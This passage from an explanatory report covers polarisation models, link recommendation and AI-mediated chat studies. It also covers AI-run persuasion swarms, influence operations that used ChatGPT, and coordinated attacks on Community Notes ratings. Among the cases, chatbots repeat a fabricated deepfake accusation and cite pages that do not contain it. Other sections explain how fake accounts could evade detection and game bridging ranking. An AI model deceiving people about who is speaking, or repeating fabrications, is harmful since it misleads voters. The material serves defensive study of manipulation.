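In the example, disagreement rises from 0 to 0.90 as polarisation falls from 4 to 1.39. A platform that wants its users to see agreeable content would therefore have a reason not to suggest the link.

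Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, looked for the network that minimises the sum of polarisation and disagreement, P + D. They used two small networks that other researchers had collected. One contained 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi assembly election, and the other 556 Reddit users who had posted in its politics forum. Software had estimated the users' opinions from the text of their posts. Musco and colleagues redesigned each network from scratch, keeping the total weight of the links fixed. P + D fell from 199.84 to 30.11 on Twitter and from 138.02 to 0.0022 on Reddit. The best networks didn't need more links than the originals and looked close to random.

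The Reddit result, a reduction of about 60,000 times, doesn't show what a platform could achieve, because no company could replace all of its users' connections. The figure also depends on how researchers turn posts into opinions. A later study of the same Reddit users put their initial polarisation at 0.0053. With so little polarisation, disagreement on a network of that size couldn't bring the total close to 138, so the two studies must have processed the opinions differently.

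Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, simulated a platform that minimises disagreement alone. People's opinions first settle as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. An administrator then strengthens links between people who agree and weakens links between people who don't, without changing anyone's total amount of interaction. The two steps repeat until nothing changes. When the administrator could alter link weights by up to half, by a root-mean-square measure, polarisation rose about 700-fold on the Reddit network and 60-fold on the Twitter one. Disagreement also rose on Reddit, although the administrator was trying to reduce it.

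Their analysis of an idealised network helps to explain these enormous multiples. It has two equal groups with inner opinions of 1 and −1, and each person has an average of c links to the other group. Polarisation, as a share of its maximum, is then approximately

1 / (2c + 1)²

With no links between the groups, the share is 100%. One cross-group link per person reduces it to 11%, which matches the four-person example after the second new link (0.44 out of 4), and five per person reduce it to 0.8%. The number of links within each group makes no difference. Chitra and Musco call this a "fragile consensus" because a network that looks united may depend on a few connections between the groups. Cutting those connections from five per person to one would raise polarisation thirteenfold.

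A large multiple can also be less alarming than it sounds when the starting value is small. Under the formula, if the Reddit network began at 0.0053, the value reported in the later study, a 700-fold increase would still leave it below 3% of the maximum.

Chitra and Musco addressed this by penalising the administrator for concentrating people's interactions on a few strong links. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so two links of weight 1 incur half the penalty of one link of weight 2. With this change, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%. If the model is right, a platform could avoid most of the harm without deliberately introducing people to their opponents.

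### Choosing a few links

A platform is more likely to suggest a few new connections than to redesign its network. In *Towards Consensus*, Rácz and Rigobon (2022) tested four ways to choose these connections, each time adding enough links to give each person one new connection on average. One method picked pairs at random. "Disagreement seeking" linked the two unconnected people whose expressed opinions were furthest apart, recalculated everyone's opinions and repeated the process. "Coordinate descent" chose the link for which a small increase in weight would reduce polarisation fastest. The last method ignored opinions and looked for bottlenecks, where only a few links joined two large parts of the network. It was designed for a setting in which an adversary chooses the opinions.

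They used the Twitter and Reddit networks, 1,222 political blogs from around the 2004 US election, and three artificial networks of 1,000 people each. The table shows how much of the original polarisation remained.

| Network | Random links | Disagreement seeking | Coordinate descent | Bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 61% | 13% | 12% | 45% |
| Reddit | 66% | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Political blogs | 60% | 22% | 22% | 41% |
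| Artificial, two communities | 73% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Artificial, a few well-connected hubs | 79% | 36% | 36% | 72% |
| Artificial, random | 90% | 59% | 59% | 83% |

Linking people who disagree did almost as well as the more complicated calculation. On Twitter, the first 50 links roughly halved polarisation. Random links worked fairly well on the blogs because liberal and conservative blogs had so few links between them that a new random link would often connect the two groups. The method based on finding bottlenecks reduced polarisation on Twitter and Reddit without making links less likely to connect people with similar opinions. A platform may therefore not need to connect its most extreme users to each other.

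Adding some links increases polarisation, even in a model where contact always pulls opinions together. Suppose Ann has an inner opinion of 1 and four friends with inner opinions of −0.4. Bob is her mirror image, with an inner opinion of −1 and four friends at 0.4. Ann's friends pull her down to 0.07, and Bob's pull him up to −0.07. Linking Ann to Bob moves them closer, to 0.04 and −0.04. But Ann was the main influence pulling her friends towards the other side, and her pull is now weaker. Her friends move from −0.17 to −0.18, Bob's move from 0.17 to 0.18, and total polarisation rises from 0.23 to 0.26. Rácz and Rigobon prove that for most possible links, there is some set of inner opinions for which adding the link increases polarisation.

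Researchers are still working on faster ways to choose links. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) also adds links one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the sum of polarisation and disagreement.

None of these methods checks whether an account belongs to a real person. Disagreement seeking would be particularly easy to exploit, because a campaign's operator could give a fake account extreme opinions and wait for the platform to recommend it to people on the other side.

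### Measuring exposure instead of opinions

Other researchers measure only what people are likely to see, without predicting how their opinions will change. Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues (2021), in *RePBublik*, studied links between web pages rather than between people. They calculated how many clicks, on average, a reader who clicks links at random would need to reach a page with the opposing view. If one in ten links on every page leads to the other side, this takes ten clicks on average. If each page gains one more such link, two in eleven lead to the other side and the average drops to 5.5.

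The algorithm adds links to the opposing side on the pages that trapped readers are most likely to pass through. It was tested on four sets of Wikipedia articles, three sets of Amazon books and a network of political blogs. In the Wikipedia articles on abortion, more than 85% of the pages on each side were at least five clicks from the other side on average. The algorithm usually reduced these distances with fewer new links than the alternatives, although on the blogs it did worse than simpler methods that chose at random among the most central pages. A standard link recommender, which suggests connections between similar pages, helped little and sometimes increased the distances. But real readers don't click at random, and somebody who dislikes the other side may never use the new links.

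*Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (Gehlot, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calculates a "perception gap" by comparing the average opinion in each person's immediate circle, including their own opinion, with the average across the network, then adding up the squared differences. In the four-person example, everyone at first sees only their own side, so the gap is 4. After persons 2 and 3 are linked, those two each see two people on their own side, counting themselves, and one on the other. The gap falls to 2.22 even if nobody changes their mind.

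This measure is more relevant to manipulation, since a synthetic consensus makes an opinion look more common than it is. However, the calculation counts every account as a person. If half the accounts in a network were fake, the "true" average would partly reflect opinions the campaign had made up, and links that brought people's impressions closer to that average would mislead them further.

### Rewiring a network over time

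*Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth, 2023) presents a model in which connections and opinions change together. It simulates 1,089 people who either support or oppose a conservation measure, with opponents in the majority at the start. After each conversation, a person might gain one link and lose another. Unlike Friedkin and Johnsen's model, this one has no permanent inner opinions, so the whole population can end up agreeing.

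The population reached agreement faster than on a fixed network when new links joined people with opposing opinions, and more slowly when they joined people who already agreed. It made little difference whether the new contact was a friend of a friend or came from a distant part of the network. Links between people with opposing opinions shortened the most polarised period but did not lower peak polarisation.

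Frei and colleagues assumed that new links between opponents survived as well as those between allies, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also included a slight outside pressure towards conservation, representing influences such as government policy and the media. This pressure is why a population that began mostly opposed to conservation ended up favouring it. The links between opponents sped up the change but did not determine its direction. If a persuasion campaign supplied the pressure instead, the same links might bring people round to its message sooner.

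### When contact pushes people apart

Musco and colleagues, Chitra and Musco, and Rácz and Rigobon all use a model in which contact can only pull opinions together. In the four-person example, if the new link between persons 2 and 3 has a weight of −0.2 rather than 1, each pushes the other away. The opinions then move beyond 1 and −1, and polarisation rises from 4 to 6.5 instead of falling.

Experiments with real people don't settle whether connecting opposing groups increases or reduces polarisation. For their 2018 paper *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues exposed Twitter users to opposing political views. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites this experiment as evidence that social media can increase polarisation, but it also cites a two-month Facebook experiment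 in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation.

The type of content may explain part of the difference. The Facebook experiment used news outlets, and a news report may provoke people less than an opponent's own posts. Piccardi's experiment on X also showed that hostile posts can worsen feelings, even when they match the reader's politics. A new link exposes a user to whatever the other person writes, including insults. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, shifting attention from allies to opponents would normally reduce polarisation, but Meta's 2020 experiment with like-minded sources found no such effect.

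Rácz and Rigobon recognise this problem and suggest linking only people whose opinions are close enough to attract each other. That would rule out many of the pairs that disagreement seeking chooses first. A platform would also need to know where attraction turns into repulsion, which probably varies by person and subject.

People can also undo a connection they don't want. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Twitter users a bot follower that appeared to share their politics, oppose them or take no side. The researchers concluded that blocking accounts from the other party helps to sort Twitter by politics. If users blocked the opposing accounts recommended to them, the network would stay as divided as before.

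### Letting people choose their company

A platform could try to make conversations with opponents pleasant enough that people keep having them, instead of choosing people's connections for them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested this with 711 US residents in 80 online sessions.

Each session had between 6 and 15 people. Participants first gave their views on seven controversial subjects, and the researchers chose the one with the most evenly spread opinions in that session. Participants then discussed it in chat rooms of three or four people, in four three-minute rounds. After every round they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

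The researchers compared four conditions, with 20 sessions in each. In one, participants had no help. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own opinion, and was told to argue for it firmly even if this was divisive. In the "relational" condition, the model also had the opinions of the others in the room. It had to stay consistent with the participant's view while acknowledging other people's points, looking for common ground and sounding cooperative. For somebody who opposed stricter immigration rules, it might agree that children's safety is key but add that supporting migrants can enrich the community. Participants could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. In the last condition, they saw a written instruction to communicate in the same cooperative way but got no suggested messages.

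Huq and colleagues measured opinion segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same room. A correlation of 1 would mean people were perfectly sorted by opinion, and 0 would mean their opinions were unrelated to their choice of room. With relational suggestions, the correlation fell by an average of 0.135 over the session. The table shows how much the correlation's change per round in each condition differed from that in the sessions without help.

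| Condition | Difference per round | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions based on the participant's own view | −0.010 | −0.049 to 0.029 |
| Suggestions that considered others' views | −0.056 | −0.095 to −0.017 |
| Written instruction only | 0.0005 | −0.025 to 0.026 |

Only the relational suggestions had a detectable effect on this measure. The self-centred suggestions may have done some harm, because the average opinions of different rooms moved apart faster in sessions with them than in sessions without help.

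About a third of participants changed rooms after each round in every condition compared, so people with relational suggestions differed from others in where they went, not in how often they moved. Without help, people's messages became less positive as the opinions in their room grew further apart, but relational suggestions largely prevented this. Rooms with many positive messages also tended to become more mixed in the next round, although this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help but not the tone of the conversation, so they can't be sure that a friendlier tone caused people to stay with opponents.

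The written instruction made messages slightly more positive, but much less so than the relational suggestions did. People may find it hard to follow such advice when they have three minutes and somebody has just contradicted them. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers ran the instruction sessions in May 2026, after the main experiment in July and August 2025, and didn't randomly assign people between the two. Participants or the political mood might have changed in the meantime.

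Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion at any point. The network became less segregated because people regrouped, while opinion polarisation stayed much the same. This is almost the reverse of the Friedkin–Johnsen calculations, in which the researchers add the links and people's opinions change. Twelve minutes of discussion may be too short for people to change their minds. It is also too short to show whether they would keep talking to opponents for weeks on a platform where they have other things to read and can leave with one click.

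The experiment is still the most encouraging evidence for structural change, because the participants chose these connections themselves and had less reason to break them. It suggests that a platform might achieve more by improving conversations between opponents than by recommending more of them. But there were few sessions, and all the discussions were live, between strangers paid to take part.

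The AI system was also designed to be cooperative, using people's honest survey answers to help each participant express their own view. A campaign would want people to adopt its view instead, and the experiment shows how much it might be able to steer a conversation. AI wrote 37% of the messages in the relational condition. Across both kinds of suggestion, participants sent 96.3% of those they used without changing a word, and people who relied more on AI also sent more messages. Huq and colleagues warn that mixing isn't always beneficial, particularly if it exposes people to misinformation or harassment. A friendly message that acknowledges everyone's concerns can keep opponents in contact whether or not it is true.

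## What AI persuasion campaigns add to the problem

A persuasion campaign could use AI systems like the one in Huq's chat rooms to create fake people as well as write messages. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a campaign could do if AI agents ran most of it. The campaigns researchers and companies have documented so far are cruder, and several had almost no audience.

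### From scripted bots to coordinated agents

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five characteristics. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, so an account can refer to a conversation from last month. They pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

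Older bot networks mostly post the same messages on a schedule, so that a ranking algorithm treats the topic as popular. This repetition also makes them easier to detect, because detection software generally looks for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. AI agents that each use different slang, photographs and posting hours would be much harder to detect this way.

Adaptation matters most for ranking because an operator can exploit a platform's formula without knowing it. The agents can post many versions of a message, see which ones spread and write new versions of those. Schroeder and colleagues think that swarms may eventually run millions of these small tests. Keeping a bridging formula secret would give only limited protection, because operators could learn much of what it rewards from the results.

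Much of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". The examples they treat as documented are narrower, and none requires thousands of agents that coordinate themselves. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets now influence debates. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data.

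### Why apparent agreement is worth faking

A swarm could plant the same story in communities that rarely talk to each other and have its accounts in each community approve of it. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus". It is persuasive because people reasonably give more weight to several independent opinions than to one.

Suppose a typical Blue would call a true story credible with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.3. One Blue's approval then doubles the odds that the story is true. If the odds start at even, approval from five independent Blues raises them to 2⁵ = 32 to 1. But if one operator runs all five accounts and would approve of the story whether or not it was true, the odds stay even. Somebody who doesn't know about the operator would still be 97% sure that the story is true.

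Bridging-based ranking adds a second incentive, because it ranks posts higher when opposing camps appear to agree on them. The most useful fake account is therefore one that passes for a member of the camp that dislikes the message. Suppose 100 Greens and 100 Blues vote on a story, and 50 Greens but only 10 Blues approve. Under the max-min rule, the story scores 10. A thousand more Green supporters would not change that, but 50 fake Blues who approve would raise Blue approval to 60 out of 150, and the score to 40.

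A campaign may also aim to prevent agreement. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to tell different communities different stories, so that the groups have less in common. A bridging feed would then rank accurate reports lower, even ones that both sides might otherwise accept.

### Two hundred accounts and a hashtag

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in a single bot farm. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that 200 of the accounts had posted in ways that could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy.

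Almost nobody seems to have noticed them. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched stored data from suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views. Searching for one hashtag may have missed some of the 200 accounts' posts, and it provides no evidence about the other 199,800 accounts.

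AI's involvement is unusually well documented here because OpenAI had already described what looks like the same operation. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose output appeared on X under the same hashtag. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial-government clients. They posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips about data centres pushing up household electricity bills. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

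The operators also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, so OpenAI could see their plans. One report, about Facebook, proposed accounts with believable daily lives, backup accounts in case of suspension, and repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. Accounts would interact with one another to make posts look popular. The plan resembles parts of Schroeder's definition, but people planned the campaign and gave the instructions. AI had taken over much of the writing, drawing and clerical work, but there is no sign that it was running the campaign.

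OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. It reported that a second group of Chinese users had failed similarly. One of them called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI has an interest in portraying criticism of data centres as foreign propaganda, and outsiders can't inspect the prompts. Its finding of low engagement is easier to trust because Linvill reached the same conclusion from different data.

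These results don't show that AI-written posts are unpersuasive. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could gather a following. If so, early removal worked, but it may work less well against accounts that first behave like ordinary users for months.

### A fake video and the chatbots that repeated it

A campaign in October 2026 reached far more people. On the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was probably AI-generated and had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for videos of fake whistleblowers. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets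 the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs to malign two Democrats, so the Talarico video may not have been the only such attack on a Senate candidate that month.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation against Talarico. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. The Council on Foreign Relations blames a "data void", a period or subject for which reliable information doesn't yet exist. There was no authoritative rebuttal when the video appeared, so a chatbot searching for the accusation would mostly find sources that repeated it. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 intended this. AI probably made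 the video and certainly helped to spread its claim, but nobody has shown how many people believed it or changed their vote because of it.

Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that leading chatbots do so much less than earlier research suggested. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's perspective, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because those studies asked too few questions of too few models. However, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the 128 answers each gave.

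The two results are compatible, because GDI deliberately asked about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Its figure shows how chatbots perform where they are weakest and shouldn't be read as a general error rate. But a campaign can choose a subject of this kind, such as an invented scandal, which has no mainstream coverage on its first day. In the last weeks before an election, the campaign may not need more time than that.

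### Persuasion in a conversation and in a feed

Schroeder and colleagues write that language models "have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings". Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative propaganda* that experiments had supported the concern in principle, but AI's usefulness to working propagandists remained difficult to establish. Similarly, DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether these campaigns influence public opinion is still in question.

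A one-to-one conversation gives a persuader advantages that a post lacks. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the messages and reply. If one of them says they distrust the government's figures, the model can try another argument. A post makes the same argument to everyone who sees it, and most of them are scrolling past.

The total effect of a message depends on how many people see it, how many of those read it and how far it moves the readers' opinions. Suppose 2% of a platform's million users see a post, a quarter of them read it, and it moves each reader by one point on a 100-point scale. The post moves 5,000 people by one point, so the average opinion on the platform moves by 0.005 points. If an AI agent instead gets 1% of users to have a conversation, and each conversation moves the user by five points, the average moves by 0.05 points, ten times as far. These numbers are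 invented, but they illustrate how something that persuades people strongly in a laboratory can still have little effect in a campaign if few people engage with it.

Posts can still change how people feel if they see enough of them, as Piccardi's experiment showed. Ranking can limit how many posts people see, but it has much less influence over a conversation that has already begun. The distinction between posts and conversations may also become less useful, because an agent can reply to people in the comments under a post or move to private messages. A swarm could use its posts to find people who are willing to talk, then do most of its persuading in those conversations.

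### Attention is scarcer than text

The best-known influence operation on social media was the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout might not capture.

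Later campaigns had similar trouble finding readers. In October 2022 Twitter released data on six fake networks aimed at the US midterms, three connected to China and three to Iran. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the networks posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. DiResta, who helped to analyse such networks at Stanford, warns against treating evidence of a campaign's effort as evidence of its impact.

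Generating more text doesn't solve this problem, because readers' time is limited. Suppose a million people each read 100 posts a day, and users write a million posts a day. Each post gets an average of 100 readers. A campaign that adds another million posts cuts the average to 50. If the feed chose posts at random, the campaign's posts would make up half of what people read. But a feed that promotes posts people respond to would show most of the campaign's posts to hardly anyone, as long as the campaign couldn't fake the responses. Engagement-based and bridging-based ranking both offer this protection, but a chronological feed doesn't, at least for posts from accounts people follow.

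This is a strong argument against judging a campaign by its size, but it has two weaknesses. The data come only from detected campaigns, and undetected ones may have been better at reaching people. The argument also assumes that AI only makes writing cheaper. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove other limits on human-run operations, such as how quickly they can learn from failure. An agent that spends a year making friends in a gardening group competes for attention differently from one that posts 3,000 comments a day. The main uncertainty is whether AI agents can win real followings at scale and keep them while slipping in political messages.

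### Changing the subject without changing minds

A campaign may not need to change anyone's beliefs. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) argue in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that Russian operations often try to change what people discuss, and they measured how well one operation, Storm-1516, had done so. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 false stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery.

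The operation spread the stories by "narrative laundering". It first placed a story online, often on a website made to look like a Western news outlet. Paid influencers and other intermediaries then passed it on, until ordinary users were repeating it without knowing where it came from. Viginum, a French government unit, examined 77 of the operation's stories and found no widespread use of bot networks to promote them.

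These stories are convenient to study because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before. Warren and colleagues counted how many posts on X about Zelensky or his wife contained each story's keywords, and compared the weeks after a release with the four weeks before. They fitted the equation

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + … + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the share of posts in week t that mention story i, and aᵢ is that story's usual share before its release. Each Week variable is 1 in its own week and 0 otherwise, so B₀ is the average increase in the week of release and B₁ is the average increase a week later. The last term, eᵢₜ, is the part of yᵢₜ that the other terms don't account for.

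They did the same for Google searches and for the share of posts that implied Zelensky was corrupt in any way. The table shows the increases in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level.

| | Share before release | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6* | +0.9* | +1.6 | +0.3 |
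| Posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8* | −0.6 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3* | +2.5* | +0.8* | +0.4 |

The rise in posts implying corruption is the most important result, because it means the stories added to such talk and didn't just replace other accusations. It is less certain than the keyword result, because it relies on a language model's classification of a sample of 40,000 posts. In a check, the model found only 58% of the posts that human coders had marked as implying corruption, so the true level is probably higher than 10.2%. The increase could also partly reflect other news, if the operation released its stories when people were already arguing about aid to Ukraine, though this would not explain the sudden interest in Zelensky's jewellery well.

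Each effect was brief, so averaged over all 78 weeks, the 11 releases raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one percentage point (6.8 × 11 ÷ 78). Warren and colleagues suggest that, if the operation's other stories were as effective, it continuously influenced 7–10% of discussion of its targeted topics. That seems too high, because that would require a new story on the same topic almost every week, and the operation spread its roughly weekly stories over many targets.

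The study nevertheless weakens the sceptical case, which relies on comparing people who saw a campaign's posts with people who didn't. If those who saw a false story move three points against Zelensky, and those who only heard about it from friends move two, the comparison shows an effect of only one point. Politicians may also respond to what people are discussing, whether or not public opinion has changed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story while attacking aid for Ukraine, although this doesn't show that the story affected her position.

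Warren and colleagues didn't examine the operation's use of AI, so how much AI contributed is unknown. They documented a campaign that paid people who already had an audience. In an interview (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*), Linvill explains that these influencers take each story to communities that want to believe it. A bridging feed would probably rank the stories low wherever the parties disagree about Zelensky, but the influencers' followers could still find them in a chronological feed.

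### Four routes to an audience

A campaign has four main ways to get around a ranking rule, and a defence can succeed against one and fail against another.

| Route | What the campaign does | What a successful defence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding feeds | Publishes huge numbers of posts, or spreads them over many accounts | The campaign's share of what people read stays small as its output grows |
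| False ratings | Runs accounts that pose as members of opposing camps and approve of its content | Real users' approval still decides what rises |
| Messages both sides like | Tests and rewrites posts until they appeal across parties | Misleading posts gain little from rewriting |
| Channels outside the ranking | Uses news outlets, chatbots, private messages or influencers' existing followers | People's total exposure falls instead of moving elsewhere |

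Flooding is the route that AI makes easiest, and the one bridging should resist best, because extra posts don't bring extra approval from the other camp. Flooding remains a serious problem for Community Notes, where every new post needs its own correction. False ratings fake approval from the other camp, so their success depends on how well a platform can detect fake members of that camp.

Messages that both sides like are harder to deal with, as in the data-centre campaign. Neither party wants higher electricity bills, and many of the posts linked to genuine local news, so a fair-minded reader on either side might have approved of them. The accounts deceived readers about who was speaking, and neither a fact-check of the article nor an honest vote on the post would reveal that. If the accounts had stayed up, a bridging feed might have helped them.

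Ranking cannot limit stories that reach people outside social networks. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, some of which legitimate outlets published. Published stories can also appear on social media as links from a trustworthy source, and a ranker such as Add News, which favours reliable outlets, could then promote them.

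As with the redundant pathways on Facebook, blocking one route may leave much of a campaign's reach intact. A defence therefore has to be judged by how much exposure to the campaign remains.

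## Coordinated manipulation of Community Notes ratings

X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and contributors' ratings, so researchers can test how false ratings would affect a working bridging system. An operator with several rater accounts could suppress an accurate note, leaving a misleading post uncorrected, or promote a misleading note on an accurate post. Suppression is easier because a note needs approval from both sides, so an attacker only has to lower its score with one of them. To promote a note, the attacker has to make it look as though people who would normally object to it approve.

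### How few ratings it takes to remove a note

In the earlier example, ten raters at +1 gave note B an average of 0.9 and ten at −1 gave it an average of 0.8, for a helpfulness score of 0.55. Suppose six more accounts at −1 rate it as 0. The average at −1 falls to 0.5 and the helpfulness score falls to 0.40. The note disappears because its score must be above 0.40, although most of its 26 raters may have called it helpful.

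Many published notes have a smaller margin above the publication threshold. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) rebuilt the core algorithm and found that notes published by X had a median score of 0.416. A note that averages 0.75 from ten raters at +1 and 0.70 from ten raters at −1 scores 0.425. One rating of 0 from an account at −1 cuts this to 0.393. According to Selvam and colleagues, a published note sometimes keeps its status until its score drops below 0.39, which partly protects it from such small changes. Under that rule, this note would keep its status after one hostile rating but lose it after a second, which would lower its score to 0.367.

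Laprevotte also simulated both kinds of attack, using 10,000 published notes and 10,000 still waiting for approval. The table shows how many notes changed status when a small group of accounts with established viewpoint scores rated them.

| Accounts, at most | Published notes suppressed | Pending notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
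| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the rebuilt algorithm approved only 59.7% of the notes that X's core algorithm had published, and it left out several of X's filters. The simulation also assumed that nobody else rated the notes in response. Still, the difference between 66.4% and 4.0% for five accounts is probably too large for these problems to explain.

Promoting a pending note is not always harmful. Laprevotte examined 529,847 pending notes that met the algorithm's main conditions apart from the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way. An operator who promoted one of these notes might be publishing an accurate correction.

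### Disabling the system

Truong and colleagues asked how many dishonest raters it would take to stop Community Notes from working at all. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.84 million ratings distributed as they are on X.

In one set of simulations, the bad raters acted independently. They rated poor notes honestly, but when a note was good enough to publish, they swapped "helpful" and "not helpful". Once about 12% of raters consistently did this, the algorithm published only bad notes. If they did it only about 70% of the time, the same thing happened when they made up more than 20% of raters.

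In another set, the bad raters coordinated to suppress good notes from one side of the viewpoint axis. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of the good notes they targeted. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%, while notes from the other side were unaffected. This is closer to what a political campaign would want, since its own side's corrections would keep appearing.

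The collapse is sudden because of the filter that drops people whose ratings too often disagree with the notes' outcomes. When bad raters are rare, they change few outcomes, so the filter removes them. When they make up more than about 12% of raters, they change enough outcomes that their ratings start to look accurate.

Divisions among honest raters made the attack easier. A coordinated group needed to make up 5% to 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the good notes it targeted, depending on how polarised raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side or the other.

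Truong and colleagues designed the simulation using data that contained about 1.15 million raters, so on X, 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts and 20% would be 230,000. An operator could manage with fewer if each account rated more notes than the average person. A persuasion campaign may need far fewer, because it only has to keep notes off its own posts rather than suppress every good note on one side. Laprevotte's results suggest that a handful of accounts might often be enough.

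### Suppression on X

The clearest case of organised suppression comes from the 2024 UK election. The news site Indicator identified five accounts that worked together to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two were active almost exclusively during the election.

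An unusually high proportion of the notes on these posts lost their "helpful" status. Nobody knows who organised the five accounts, and it isn't clear how much they achieved by themselves, because other Conservative supporters may have been rating the same notes down. The accounts didn't always succeed, and some of their objections to the notes were correct.

An operator can also recruit real people in public. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a false post on X claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note correcting it gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The account behind the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The Tow Center found at least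 twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. It couldn't show how many subscribers responded, and notes often lose their status without any such appeal.

Neither case required AI or a large network of fake accounts. If DiResta is right about why the accurate notes on the Los Angeles election rumour failed, raters can suppress notes without coordinating. It may be hard to tell from the ratings alone whether they came from a paid group or from many supporters who reached the same verdict independently.

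### The influence of the most active raters

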